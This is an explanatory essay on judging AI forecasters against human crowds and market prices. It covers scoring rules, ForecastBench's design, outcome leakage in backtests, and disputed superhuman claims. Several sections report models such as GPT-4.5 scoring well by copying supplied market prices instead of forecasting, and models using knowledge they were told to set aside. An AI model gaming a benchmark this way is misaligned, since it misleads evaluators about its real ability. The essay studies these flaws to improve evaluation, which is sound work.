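# Comparing AI and human forecasters when the AI can read human forecasts

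## Forecasts, crowds and scores

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probabilities of future events by weighing the evidence about each one. People do it in tournaments, on forecasting websites and in betting markets. AI systems built on language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) now do it alongside them. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) judged in November that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. But many of those questions already have a human forecast online, which a system that can search the web can find. If the system submits that forecast as its own, it scores about as well as the humans did, so a good score doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the AI.

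### Crowd forecasts and market prices

A probability forecast assigns a number from 0% to 100% to a question that will have a definite answer by a set date. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives an example from ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters: will US health authorities report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu before January 1, 2026? A forecast of 10% is not simply wrong if the count reaches 10,000, but anyone can check a long run of forecasts against the outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if about 10% of the events they put at 10% happen, about 60% of those they put at 60%, and so on.

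A crowd forecast is a single probability that combines many people's forecasts. The simplest method is to average them, so if one person gives 80% and another gives 90%, the crowd forecast is 85%. Another common method is to take the median, which a few extreme forecasts barely affect.

Part of the crowd's advantage is arithmetic. The error on a question can be measured as the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If two people forecast 30% and 90% and the event happens, their errors are 0.49 and 0.01, which average 0.25. Their average forecast, 60%, has an error of only 0.16. The difference, 0.09, is the variance of the two forecasts. For any number of people, the error of the average forecast equals the average person's error minus the variance of the forecasts. The crowd therefore never does worse than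 its members do on average, and it gains most when they disagree most. Averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares, so if the whole crowd has read the same mistaken article, their forecasts will differ little and the average will be wrong too.

This doesn't guarantee that the crowd beats *most* of its members (in the example, the person at 90% did better than the pair). The crowd gets ahead of most members over many questions, because plenty of people beat it on any one question but few keep doing so over dozens. Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, runs a yearly forecasting contest. Its *Who Predicted 2022?* reports that the plain average of 508 entrants' forecasts landed at the 84th percentile, level with the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments). The average forecast of the 12 superforecasters who took part reached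 the 97th. A year later, with about 3,300 entrants, *Who Predicted 2023?* put the plain average at the 95th percentile and the median superforecaster only at the 70th. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* describes an entrant who placed 218th out of 4,557 but was closer to the truth than the crowd forecast on only 13 of 32 questions.

A prediction market produces a crowd forecast through trading. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 36 cents implies a probability of 36%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 50% expects to gain 14 cents on each contract they buy, and their buying pushes the price up. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) attributes the accuracy of these prices to traders who know the subject, bet repeatedly, and react to news and to each other.

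A market price only approximates a probability. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which compares language models with prices on the exchange Polymarket, notes that reading prices as probabilities needs care when traders' beliefs differ. Markets reached the 99.5th percentile in the 2022 contest, but their traders could do as much research as they liked, while contest entrants had five minutes a question. In 2023 Manifold, where people bet play money, reached only the 89th percentile, worse than the median forecast of a random group of 150 entrants. The best aggregate that year, at the 99.5th percentile, came from Metaculus, a website that asks its users for probabilities and gave more weight to those with better records. Medians and market prices are both crowd forecasts, and each combines many people's views into one number that a person or program can look up.

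### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecaster's forecasts and the outcomes. The score on one question is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

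Even a forecaster who knows the exact chances does not score 0. Suppose an event has probability p and the forecaster says p. With probability p the event happens and the error is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − p it fails to happen and the error is p². The expected Brier score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)[(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p).

A forecaster who reports the true probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), where lower is better. This is 0.16 when p is 80%, 0.21 at 70%, and 0.0475 at 5%. Reporting a different number f raises the expected score by the square of the error, to p(1 − p) + (f − p)². For example, saying 90% when the chance is 80% raises it from 0.16 to 0.17. This scoring rule is "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting what they believe.

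Because of the p(1 − p) term, a Brier score depends heavily on which questions the forecaster faced. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test in which half the questions are coin flips and half concern rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips scores 0.125. A forecaster who has no insight into the rare events but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10 and looks clearly better. Comparing raw Brier scores from different sets of questions is therefore close to meaningless.

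Calibration cannot replace a score either. In another of their examples, 100 cardinals enter a conclave and one forecaster gives each of them a 1% chance of becoming pope. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated but provides almost no information about who will be chosen. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. These forecasts are worse calibrated, since one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but they are plainly more useful. The Brier score, on which lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster (0.0085) ahead of the first (0.0099).

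The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Higher is better and 0 is perfect. A forecast of 80% scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. A calibrated forecaster's expected score at 80% is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for always forecasting 50%, a difference of 0.19 nats (the unit of the log score). The log score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.1% rather than 1%, the Brier score barely changes (0.998 against 0.980), while the log score is 2.3 nats lower. A forecast of 0% for something that happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus bases the "peer scores" in its tournaments on differences in log scores, so they compare a forecaster with others on the same questions.

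The third number ForecastBench reports is the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A Brier score of 0.16 gives an index of 60, always answering 50% gives 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The index is not a percentage of correct answers. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not is on the right side of 50% every time but has an index of 51. Because of the square root, the index is also not strictly proper, which Kučinskas and colleagues at first denied and then conceded in a correction. On a single question, a forecaster who believes 70% gets the best expected index by saying 100%. With ten independent questions the best answer is already very close to the honest one, so across the hundreds of questions on ForecastBench the distortion is tiny.

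The published index also adjusts for question difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) works through the calculation for questions from prediction platforms. On the 57 such questions that had settled by August 2026, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market price's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. ForecastBench adds this difference to the market's average Brier score over its whole pool of questions, then 0.0769, which gives a rescaled score of 0.0596 and an index of 75.6. As more questions settle, the pool average changes, and so does the index. The superforecasters' index had been 80.3 in April, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024.

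### What an AI forecasting system is

A language model can answer a forecasting question without searching, but its information stops at about the date its training data ends. Most forecasting systems therefore add a search step. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of ten language models, the program sets up the question, and the model either requests a search or gives a probability. The program runs any searches, and the loop repeats until the model gives a probability. The simple bots that Metaculus runs to compare models each use one fixed prompt, one model and, usually, the news search service AskNews.

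Commercial systems have more parts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the company Cassi's system, which breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce the final number. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked another company's system, FutureSearch, how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

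An AI agent whose search can find obscure material can also find a market price. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) mentions an agent that read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board and watched Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville works with Preseen, the company that makes the agent.

Combining several models' forecasts seems to improve accuracy less than combining several people's. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark of forecasting agents, the mean and the median of four models had Brier scores of 0.219 and 0.215, against 0.217 for the best single model. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, the average of the language models had roughly twice the market's Brier score. Schoenegger and colleagues had earlier found a crowd of twelve models about as accurate as a human crowd. The two findings are compatible because that human crowd was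 a panel of people who each answered without seeing the others' answers, and such a panel is much easier to match than a market whose traders keep updating.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

That difference in opponents is one reason "superhuman forecasting" is ambiguous. The phrase can mean that an AI is more accurate than people, more accurate than the crowd forecast it could read, or able to improve that crowd forecast.

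In this example, each event in a long list has a 50% chance beforehand. The crowd has evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, so it forecasts 80% when the evidence favours the event and 20% when it does not. An AI has separate evidence that is right 70% of the time and, working alone, it forecasts 70% or 30%. The two kinds of evidence are independent given the outcome, which means that once an event's outcome is fixed, knowing whether the crowd's evidence was misleading does not help predict whether the AI's was. This assumption favours the AI, because real crowds and real AI systems read much of the same news. All the forecasters here are calibrated, and their expected scores follow from the formulas above.

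| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Brier Index at that Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 50.0 |
| AI alone (70% or 30%) | 0.21 | −0.61 | 54.2 |
| Crowd (80% or 20%) | 0.16 | −0.50 | 60.0 |

Claims that AI is more accurate than people get the headlines. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that Cassi's system and several others were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared the ten best bots in a Metaculus tournament with ten Pros, paid forecasters whom Metaculus selects for their record on its questions. The Pros led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the toy example, an AI can get this kind of result by ignoring its own evidence and submitting the crowd's 80% or 20%. It then scores 0.16 and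 beats any person whose evidence is right only 70% of the time.

Copying a crowd forecast doesn't help an AI beat it. An AI's edge is how much better it scores than the crowd forecast on the same questions, so a copier's edge is zero. The AI working alone has an edge of 0.16 − 0.21 = −0.05. Dominus points out that ForecastBench entries can match the superforecasters without beating the price that both could see. After correcting for running 527 such tests, he found no entry that demonstrably beat the price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

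An AI can fail that test and still be worth consulting, because it may have evidence that the crowd lacks. Suppose the crowd's evidence alone puts the odds of an event at 4 to 1 in favour, or 80%. If the AI's evidence also favours the event and multiplies the odds by 7/3, they rise to 28 to 3, or about 90%. If the AI's evidence is equally strong but points the other way, the odds fall to 12 to 7, or about 63%. Somebody who had only the crowd forecast would say 80% in both cases, about 10 points too low in the first and 17 too high in the second. The AI's contribution is the improvement in score from combining its forecast with the crowd's, and here it is positive even though the AI is less accurate than the crowd.

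Studies differ on whether current systems improve on the crowd's forecast when the two are combined. Halawi and colleagues found that giving the model a weight of 0.2 and the crowd 0.8 could beat either alone. *ForecastGym* tried the same weights on newer models and got a Brier score of 0.179, slightly worse than the 0.176 for the market price alone.

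## How human forecasts reach an AI system

An AI system can get a human forecast from its prompt, a prediction market's page, the news or its training data. A separate problem in backtests, which use past events, is that the AI may come across the outcome itself.

### Prompts, market pages and the news

Human forecasts reach an AI system most directly through the prompt. Half of the 500 questions in each ForecastBench round come from betting markets and forecasting platforms, and the organizers supply the crowd forecast with each of these questions. The crowd forecast dates from the day the organizers assembled the question set, ten days before forecasts are due. The human forecasters were also given the crowd forecasts. Dominus found them on all 90 market questions in the superforecasters' set, and one superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

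An AI that can search the web can find human forecasts even if the organizers don't supply them. ForecastBench takes questions from Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and a fourth platform, so searching for a question's wording is a good way to find the page that shows the crowd forecast. That forecast will also be newer than any the organizers supplied. Paleka and colleagues point out that ForecastBench used the crowd forecast as its gold standard on questions that had not yet settled, so a system could match that standard by looking up the forecast.

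Blocking the market sites would not hide the price from an AI, because news stories repeat it. Before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 99% of traders on the exchange Kalshi expected the Fed to hold interest rates steady. The story presumably misreported a 99-cent price, which doesn't measure how many traders hold a view, but an AI that reads it still gets the number. Analysts' opinions are just as easy to find. Cooper (2026), in *MNI Fed Preview*, collected 29 analysts' previews of the July 2026 meeting, and all of them expected no change. An AI could read that page and forecast a 98% chance of no change without looking at any economic data.

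Several of these sources can also repeat the same information. The exchange operator CME runs a tool called FedWatch, which turns the prices of interest rate futures into a probability for each possible Fed decision. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* says that Polymarket simply tracked CME's prices before one December meeting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with markets. If its claim is right, Polymarket's forecast added almost nothing to FedWatch's, and an AI that saw the two agree had little reason to become more confident.

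### Old forecasts in the training data

Even with the search tool turned off, a model may have learned the crowd's view from its training data. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a Manifold market on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it, and explaining their bets, since May 2023. A model whose training data ended in late 2024 could have read more than a year of these bets and explanations. Comparing the model with the market would then be circular, since the model could just repeat the market's probability.

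An AI system that draws on human forecasts is said to be "piggybacking", whether it gets them from training data or from search. Piggybacking also affects comparisons between AI systems, because one model may have seen more human forecasts than another with a similar training cutoff. Forecasts from training data help less because they are old. A model that relied on them would do badly on questions where the crowd had since changed its forecast.

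People on forecasting platforms can also see the crowd forecast, but Paleka and colleagues argue that they have an incentive to do better than it, whereas an AI can earn the label "human-level" by doing equally well. They therefore propose measuring how much an AI improves on the crowd forecast, which would let testers openly give it past market prices. Their argument is about what a good score can prove. They do not identify any system that copied the crowd, and they say they have no proof that the flaws they list inflated published results. They also note that developers can unintentionally exploit a flaw just by trying to raise their system's score.

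Developers sometimes deliberately use crowd forecasts as a target for an AI system. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, describes an attempt to find a prompt that would bring GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to the Metaculus crowd forecast. The new prompt beat the original when scored against the crowd forecast, but it did worse on about 350 live questions in autumn 2025, earning 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71 for the original. One of several untested explanations in the synthesis is that the crowd forecasts used as targets were out of date.

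### Backtests that leak the outcome

Live tests can take months, so developers often use backtests. They pick a past date, limit the AI to information from before that date, and ask about events whose outcomes are now known. If the AI sees later information, it can score well without forecasting or copying human forecasts.

Date limits on web searches are unreliable. A publisher may update an article but leave its original date in place, a sidebar or comment may be newer than the article beside it, and the search engine may have the wrong date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

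Even a page unchanged since publication can leak information about later events if today's search engine ranks it highly because of them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article may contain nothing from after 2020, but its high rank probably reflects the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. An AI forecasting as if it were 2019 would get a hint that nobody had at the time.

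Filtering out pages that mention later events helps with the first problem but introduces another bias. Suppose an article originally said that a merger was likely to fail, and its publisher updated it when the merger went through. A forecaster at the time would have read the original version. The filter removes the article, so the AI never reads the misleading evidence and looks more accurate than it is. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching only Wikipedia and news sites with reliable dates, or keeping an archive of web pages from each period. Fixing the ranking would require an older or much simpler search method, which would probably find less.

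It's hard to say how much leakage a backtest can tolerate. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the developers of AIA Forecaster found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. The share of questions affected could be much higher. If a system read 20 results per question and the leaks fell at random, 28% of questions would have at least one (1 − (1 − 0.0165)²⁰). The true share is probably lower, because leaks are likely to cluster on a few questions. Even so, leaks that cut the Brier score from 0.15 to 0 on 2% of the questions would account for the system's whole lead over the superforecaster median in the backtest (0.108 against 0.111).

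A model may also remember events from after its stated training cutoff. Developers publish the cutoff to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and they don't guarantee that it knows nothing about later events. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They concede that it could have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they did not know the outcome.

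Sometimes the choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a tester in 2025 includes the question in a backtest. An AI that knows it is 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not be settled until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset and at least 10% in another. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a different bias, since the news mostly covers things that happened. On one such dataset, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

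### The claims of 2024

These problems were central to a dispute in September 2024, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, released a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. The bot consisted of two prompts for GPT-4o and a basic news search. In its announcement, the organization said that AI could predict the future "at a superhuman level". More than half a million people viewed the announcement within two days.

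The claim of superhuman accuracy rested on a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives Brier scores of 0.0999 for the bot and 0.0952 for the crowd, so the bot was slightly worse. The researchers then recalibrated the bot's forecasts with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past forecasts and outcomes to correct consistent over- or underconfidence. This improved the bot's score to 0.0934, a lead of 0.0018 over the crowd, whose forecasts they did not recalibrate.

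Nikos Bosse and three colleagues at FutureSearch replied that month with *Contra Papers Claiming Superhuman AI Forecasting*, which covers FiveThirtyNine and three other papers from 2024. It opens by disclosing that FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and would lose out if such simple systems worked. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) summed up the reply as two complaints, that some of the AI systems may already have had the answers and that some of the researchers had defined "human level" so loosely that mediocre systems qualified.

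The complaint about leaked outcomes applied most clearly to FiveThirtyNine. FutureSearch reported evidence of contamination in FiveThirtyNine's backtest, and said the results did not seem to hold up when Danny Halawi, the lead author of one of the other papers, tried a different set of questions. A paper by Hsieh and colleagues had a related problem because it compared Manifold prices from April 15, 2024 with AI forecasts from an unspecified later date, and relied on Google's date limit to exclude newer information.

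The complaint about loose definitions applied to Schoenegger and colleagues' comparison of twelve models with a human crowd. The study used 31 questions and counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The human crowd scored 0.19, so any score up to 0.271 counted as equivalent, including the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. FutureSearch thought much better of Halawi and colleagues' paper and objected mainly to how it presented the results. The paper's abstract described the system as nearing the crowd, but the system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, and the paper treated a difference of 0.02 as large.

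Copying human forecasts is a separate problem from leaked outcomes, and the two affect scores differently. Leaked outcomes can make an AI score much better than the crowd, while an AI that copies the crowd's forecast can only match it, unless it copies a later forecast than the one it is compared with. That could have happened in Hsieh and colleagues' test, where an AI that found a late-April price might have beaten the April 15 price without knowing any outcomes. In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, copying a current forecast is unlikely to have mattered much, because nine of the twelve models had no internet access and the researchers took the median of all twelve.

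FutureSearch, though, proposed calling an AI superhuman if it consistently beats the crowd forecast on many randomly chosen questions from a good platform, and human-level if it performs on par with the crowd. An AI that copies the crowd forecast would therefore count as human-level but not superhuman.

FutureSearch concluded that no AI forecaster yet built was likely to be close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus forecasters. Live test results from the time support this. In the third quarter of 2024, a team of the best bots on Metaculus finished 11.3 points per question behind the Pros, according to Wilson, and in the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20. By spring 2026 the gap had shrunk to 1.25, and that summer it was smaller still. FutureSearch's complaint about leaks does not apply to these newer results, because the events had not happened when the forecasts were made. Bots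 in a live test can still piggyback on a current crowd forecast if they can find one.

### The Financial Times test on interest rates

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared an AI system with market prices and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The backtest started with the November 2024 meeting and had controls on what the model could already know. Good Judgment describes the comparison in *Not So Fast*, which favours the human forecasts that Good Judgment sells. The AI did about as well as the market. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, likewise wrote that AI systems do no better than the market on interest rate decisions, but no worse.

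The AI's written reasons suggest why it and the market were so close. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed FedWatch and Polymarket as the starting points for its forecast. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet tell where the market was wrong. A system that starts from the market price and has little to add should tie with the market.

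Good Judgment goes further and argues that an AI anchored to market trackers will always move when the market moves, but its own account of September 2025 doesn't quite fit this. Before the Fed's meeting that month, the market-implied chance of a rate cut was in the low 90s, the superforecasters stayed at 100%, and the AI dropped below 90% before it came back into line. So the AI was reading the market price but adjusting it, and it adjusted in the wrong direction, because the Fed did cut rates. The dip is also mild evidence that the controls worked, since an AI that had seen the outcome would more likely have been too confident than too cautious.

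One meeting is weak evidence of who has better judgement. If the market was at 92% and the AI at 88%, their Brier scores were 0.0064 and 0.0144, against 0 for the superforecasters. A forecaster who says 100% whenever a cut looks likely will often gain by similarly small margins but occasionally score 1, the worst possible score. Over a longer period, superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024–2025, according to an earlier *Financial Times* comparison by Joel Suss quoted in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*. But the Fed normally decides on rates only eight times a year, so there were just 13 scheduled meetings from November 2024 to April 2026, and many of those decisions were probably close to certain by the final week. With so few cases, a tie between the AI and the market can't rule out a modest advantage for either.

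### Detecting copying

Most AI systems don't say plainly that they used a market price, and their written reasons may not show how much weight they gave it, so analysts also compare the forecasts with market prices. One measure is the correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly in step. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of ForecastBench forecasts had a correlation with the market price above 0.95, including 9 above 0.99. Good Judgment emphasizes one such figure, 0.994 for GPT-4.5.

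A high correlation is easier to get than it sounds. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster will agree with the market on most of those. Suppose half the prices are 2% or 98% and the other half are 35% or 65%, with each pair split evenly. A forecaster gives the market's number on the near-certain questions and is 15 points away from it, in a random direction, on every other one. The variance of the prices is

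½ × 0.48² + ½ × 0.15² = 0.126,

and the disagreements add ½ × 0.15² = 0.011 to the variance of the forecasts. The correlation is √(0.126/0.138) = 0.96. This forecaster disagrees substantially with the market on every open question and still lands above 0.95. The measure can mislead in the other way as well, because someone who halved every price would have a correlation of exactly 1 without matching any price above 0%.

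Counting near-exact matches avoids that last problem. Dominus counts a forecast as a match if it falls within half a percentage point of the market price, and reports the share of matches for several anonymous entries near the top of the leaderboard. The share was 67% for an entry called red-lizard, 58% for blue-turtle, and between 41% and 47% for several others. Near-certain questions inflate these numbers too. For example, an AI that rounds its own estimate to 1% would match a market price of 1.2%. An entry could reach 50% by matching the market only on the near-certain half of the questions.

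The figure for red-lizard is harder to explain that way. If its questions had the usual mix, it must have matched the price on about a third of the open questions, even if it matched on every near-certain one. If an independent forecaster's answers to those open questions were spread around the market price with a standard deviation of 10 points, only about 4% would land within half a point of it. So red-lizard probably used a price. The matches can't show whether the price came from the prompt or from a search, or whether the AI repeated the number or studied the question and decided the number was about right, as the superforecaster did at 36%.

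Agreement without a high rate of exact matches is even weaker evidence that an AI used the crowd forecast, because two good forecasters who read the same news should give similar answers. In the earlier example, where the crowd says 80% or 20% depending on its evidence, an AI that had the same evidence and weighed it correctly would match the crowd every time, even if it never saw the crowd forecast. Dominus therefore treats all of these figures as measures of resemblance, which don't show how an entry arrived at its forecasts.

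An experiment can show the effect of the supplied price better than either measure. ForecastBench runs some of its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without it, so any consistent difference between the two sets of forecasts comes from the price. Nobody has published such a comparison for the outside entries, whose developers do not disclose what was in their prompts.

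## What copying the crowd earns

In the running example, an AI that relies only on its own evidence has an expected Brier score of 0.21, one that submits the crowd forecast has an expected score of 0.16, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The AI that copies the crowd would rank first on a leaderboard even if it had no evidence of its own about the events.

An AI that correctly combines its own evidence with the crowd forecast does better still. The crowd's evidence is right 80% of the time and the AI's 70%, so they agree in 62% of cases (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). With the combined forecasts of about 90% when they agree and 63% when they conflict, the expected Brier score is

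0.62 × 0.903 × 0.097 + 0.38 × 0.632 × 0.368 = 0.143.

An AI that has been forecasting alone therefore gains 0.05 by copying the crowd, and only another 0.017 by learning to combine the crowd's forecast with its own properly. A developer who wants to climb a leaderboard can get most of the available improvement from the free crowd forecast.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, for example, has a bank of real questions that a program updates every night. Every two weeks, the program draws 250 "market" questions and 250 "dataset" questions.

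The market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the Rand Forecasting Initiative. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), who introduced the benchmark in *ForecastBench*, say they favour heavily traded questions because these tend to be of higher quality. Heavy trading also tends to make prices more accurate, so copying them probably earns a better score here than it would on a random sample of markets.

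The program generates the dataset questions by filling in templates with figures from Wikipedia, Yahoo Finance, two collections of economic statistics and ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. One question is whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given 30-day period than its recent average. The prompt includes the current value of the series, but there is no crowd forecast to copy. Each dataset question requires up to eight forecasts, for dates from a week to ten years ahead, while a market question requires only one.

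Each question set is built ten days before the deadline, which leaves time to survey human forecasters when there is a human round. In the original design, AI developers received the questions only 24 hours before the deadline. That is too little time for people to answer them all by hand, but plenty for a program to look up 250 current prices. The overall score is the average of the market score and the dataset score, so copying can help with only half of it.

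Karger and colleagues originally filled in any missing market forecast with the crowd forecast from the day of the deadline, so that entrants would gain no advantage by collecting prices from the market sites. As a result, a model that failed to answer received a newer crowd forecast than the one in its prompt. According to Dominus, a missing answer now counts as 50%.

ForecastBench publishes two leaderboards. The baseline board ranks models as released, without giving them the market price, search or other tools. On the tournament board, entrants receive the market price and may use any tools, extra training or combination of models. The July 2026 claim that AI had reached parity with superforecasters is based on the tournament board.

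### GPT-4.5 and the supplied price

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.5 ranked first on the tournament board for market questions, even though OpenAI had released it in February and several newer models had entered since. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median gap was half a percentage point. Bastani and colleagues concluded that GPT-4.5 and several other models were simply copying the prices.

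A high correlation alone would be weak evidence of copying, but the organizers ran GPT-4.5 themselves, with a basic prompt and no access to news. It could learn about events in the weeks before the deadline only from the price, so the price is by far the most likely reason for such close agreement on so many questions.

GPT-4.5 copied the price it was supplied, which was about ten days old. Bastani and colleagues point out that a model could do better by looking up the current price. On 3,175 settled questions, Dominus later found a Brier score of 0.084 for the supplied price and 0.077 for the price on the day of the deadline.

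Copying also obscured how quickly the models were improving. The best Brier score on market questions improved by 0.015 a year on the tournament board and by 0.036 a year on the baseline board, where the models had no price to copy. This is probably because even a weak model can score nearly as well as the price by staying close to it, which leaves a stronger model little room to score better. Bastani and colleagues therefore treated the baseline board as the better guide to progress on market questions.

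Models on the baseline board get no news, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a complete forecasting system would do. Bastani and colleagues expected that models would increasingly search for information without being told to and would find market prices that way, which would make the boards less distinct. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus in August 2026 that it plans to retire the baseline board.

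### The same model with and without the price

Dominus analysed 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs in which ForecastBench tested its own models with and without the price. Adding the price improved the score in 29 of the 30 runs, and the median gain was 15.66 points on the Brier Index, where higher is better. The median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than the 50 a forecaster would score by always answering 50%.

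Even with the price, the models scored below the copying baseline of 70.93, the index an entrant would get by submitting each supplied price unchanged. Converting back from the index gives Brier scores of about 0.235 without the price, 0.102 with it and 0.085 for the copying baseline. So the models got nearly 90% of the improvement that copying would have given them, and lost the rest by changing the price.

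The size of that loss suggests how far the models' forecasts were from the prices, since an error in a forecast raises its expected Brier score by the square of the error. If the prices were calibrated and the models' changes to them were no better than random, a loss of 0.017 corresponds to a typical change of about 13 percentage points (√0.017 = 0.13). Such a model would score best by copying the price. This would explain how GPT-4.5 beat newer models on these questions, since its forecasts were typically within half a percentage point of the price.

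The first ForecastBench round, in July 2024, shows the same pattern. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, compared 46 matched set-ups built on 17 models. Vaticinus develops forecasting systems and published the analysis on its own website. For all 17 models, supplying the price moved the forecasts closer to it and improved the Brier score, by a median of 0.033. That is about a quarter of the gain in Dominus's pairs, so how much a price helps evidently depends heavily on the models and the questions.

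Vaticinus Research also ranked all 130 model set-ups in that round by their Brier scores on market questions, where lower scores are better. Fourteen of the top 15 had the market price in their prompts. The top set-up, a version of GPT-4o, scored 0.100. Copying the market price would have scored 0.069, better than every model in the ranking.

Those models had at most a basic news search. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on the system of that name, tested whether the price still helps an AI that does its own research. The researchers ran the system with and without search, and with and without the price, on the 76 market questions from ForecastBench's first human comparison. In the runs without the price, they blocked the largest prediction market sites so the system couldn't find it there. The table shows the system's Brier scores and those that Karger and colleagues reported for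 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in that comparison.

| Forecaster | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no search | 0.133 | 0.107 |
| AIA Forecaster, search off | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| AIA Forecaster, search on | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| The price alone | – | 0.096 |

With search turned off, giving the AIA system the price closed 42% of the gap to its score with search. A price already reflects much of the news, so it can partly replace a search. This may be why Karger and colleagues found that giving models news articles didn't help. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had the price in its prompt, adding news made its overall score slightly worse, from 0.122 to 0.127.

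The price also accounts for all of Claude's advantage over the version that wasn't shown it. Both versions scored 0.138 on the dataset questions, which had no crowd forecast. If Claude had submitted the price on every market question, its overall score would have been about 0.117 ((0.138 + 0.096) / 2), ahead of the general public's median forecast at 0.121 but still well behind superforecasters at 0.096.

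The AIA system with search is the only entry in the table that did better than the price alone, and it did so without seeing the price. But this was a backtest on only 76 questions, and the system's search results sometimes leaked outcomes. Its developers also tested it on a harder set of 1,610 forecasts about heavily traded markets in politics, economics and technology. On that set the price scored 0.111 and the system scored 0.126, so copying the price would have done better.

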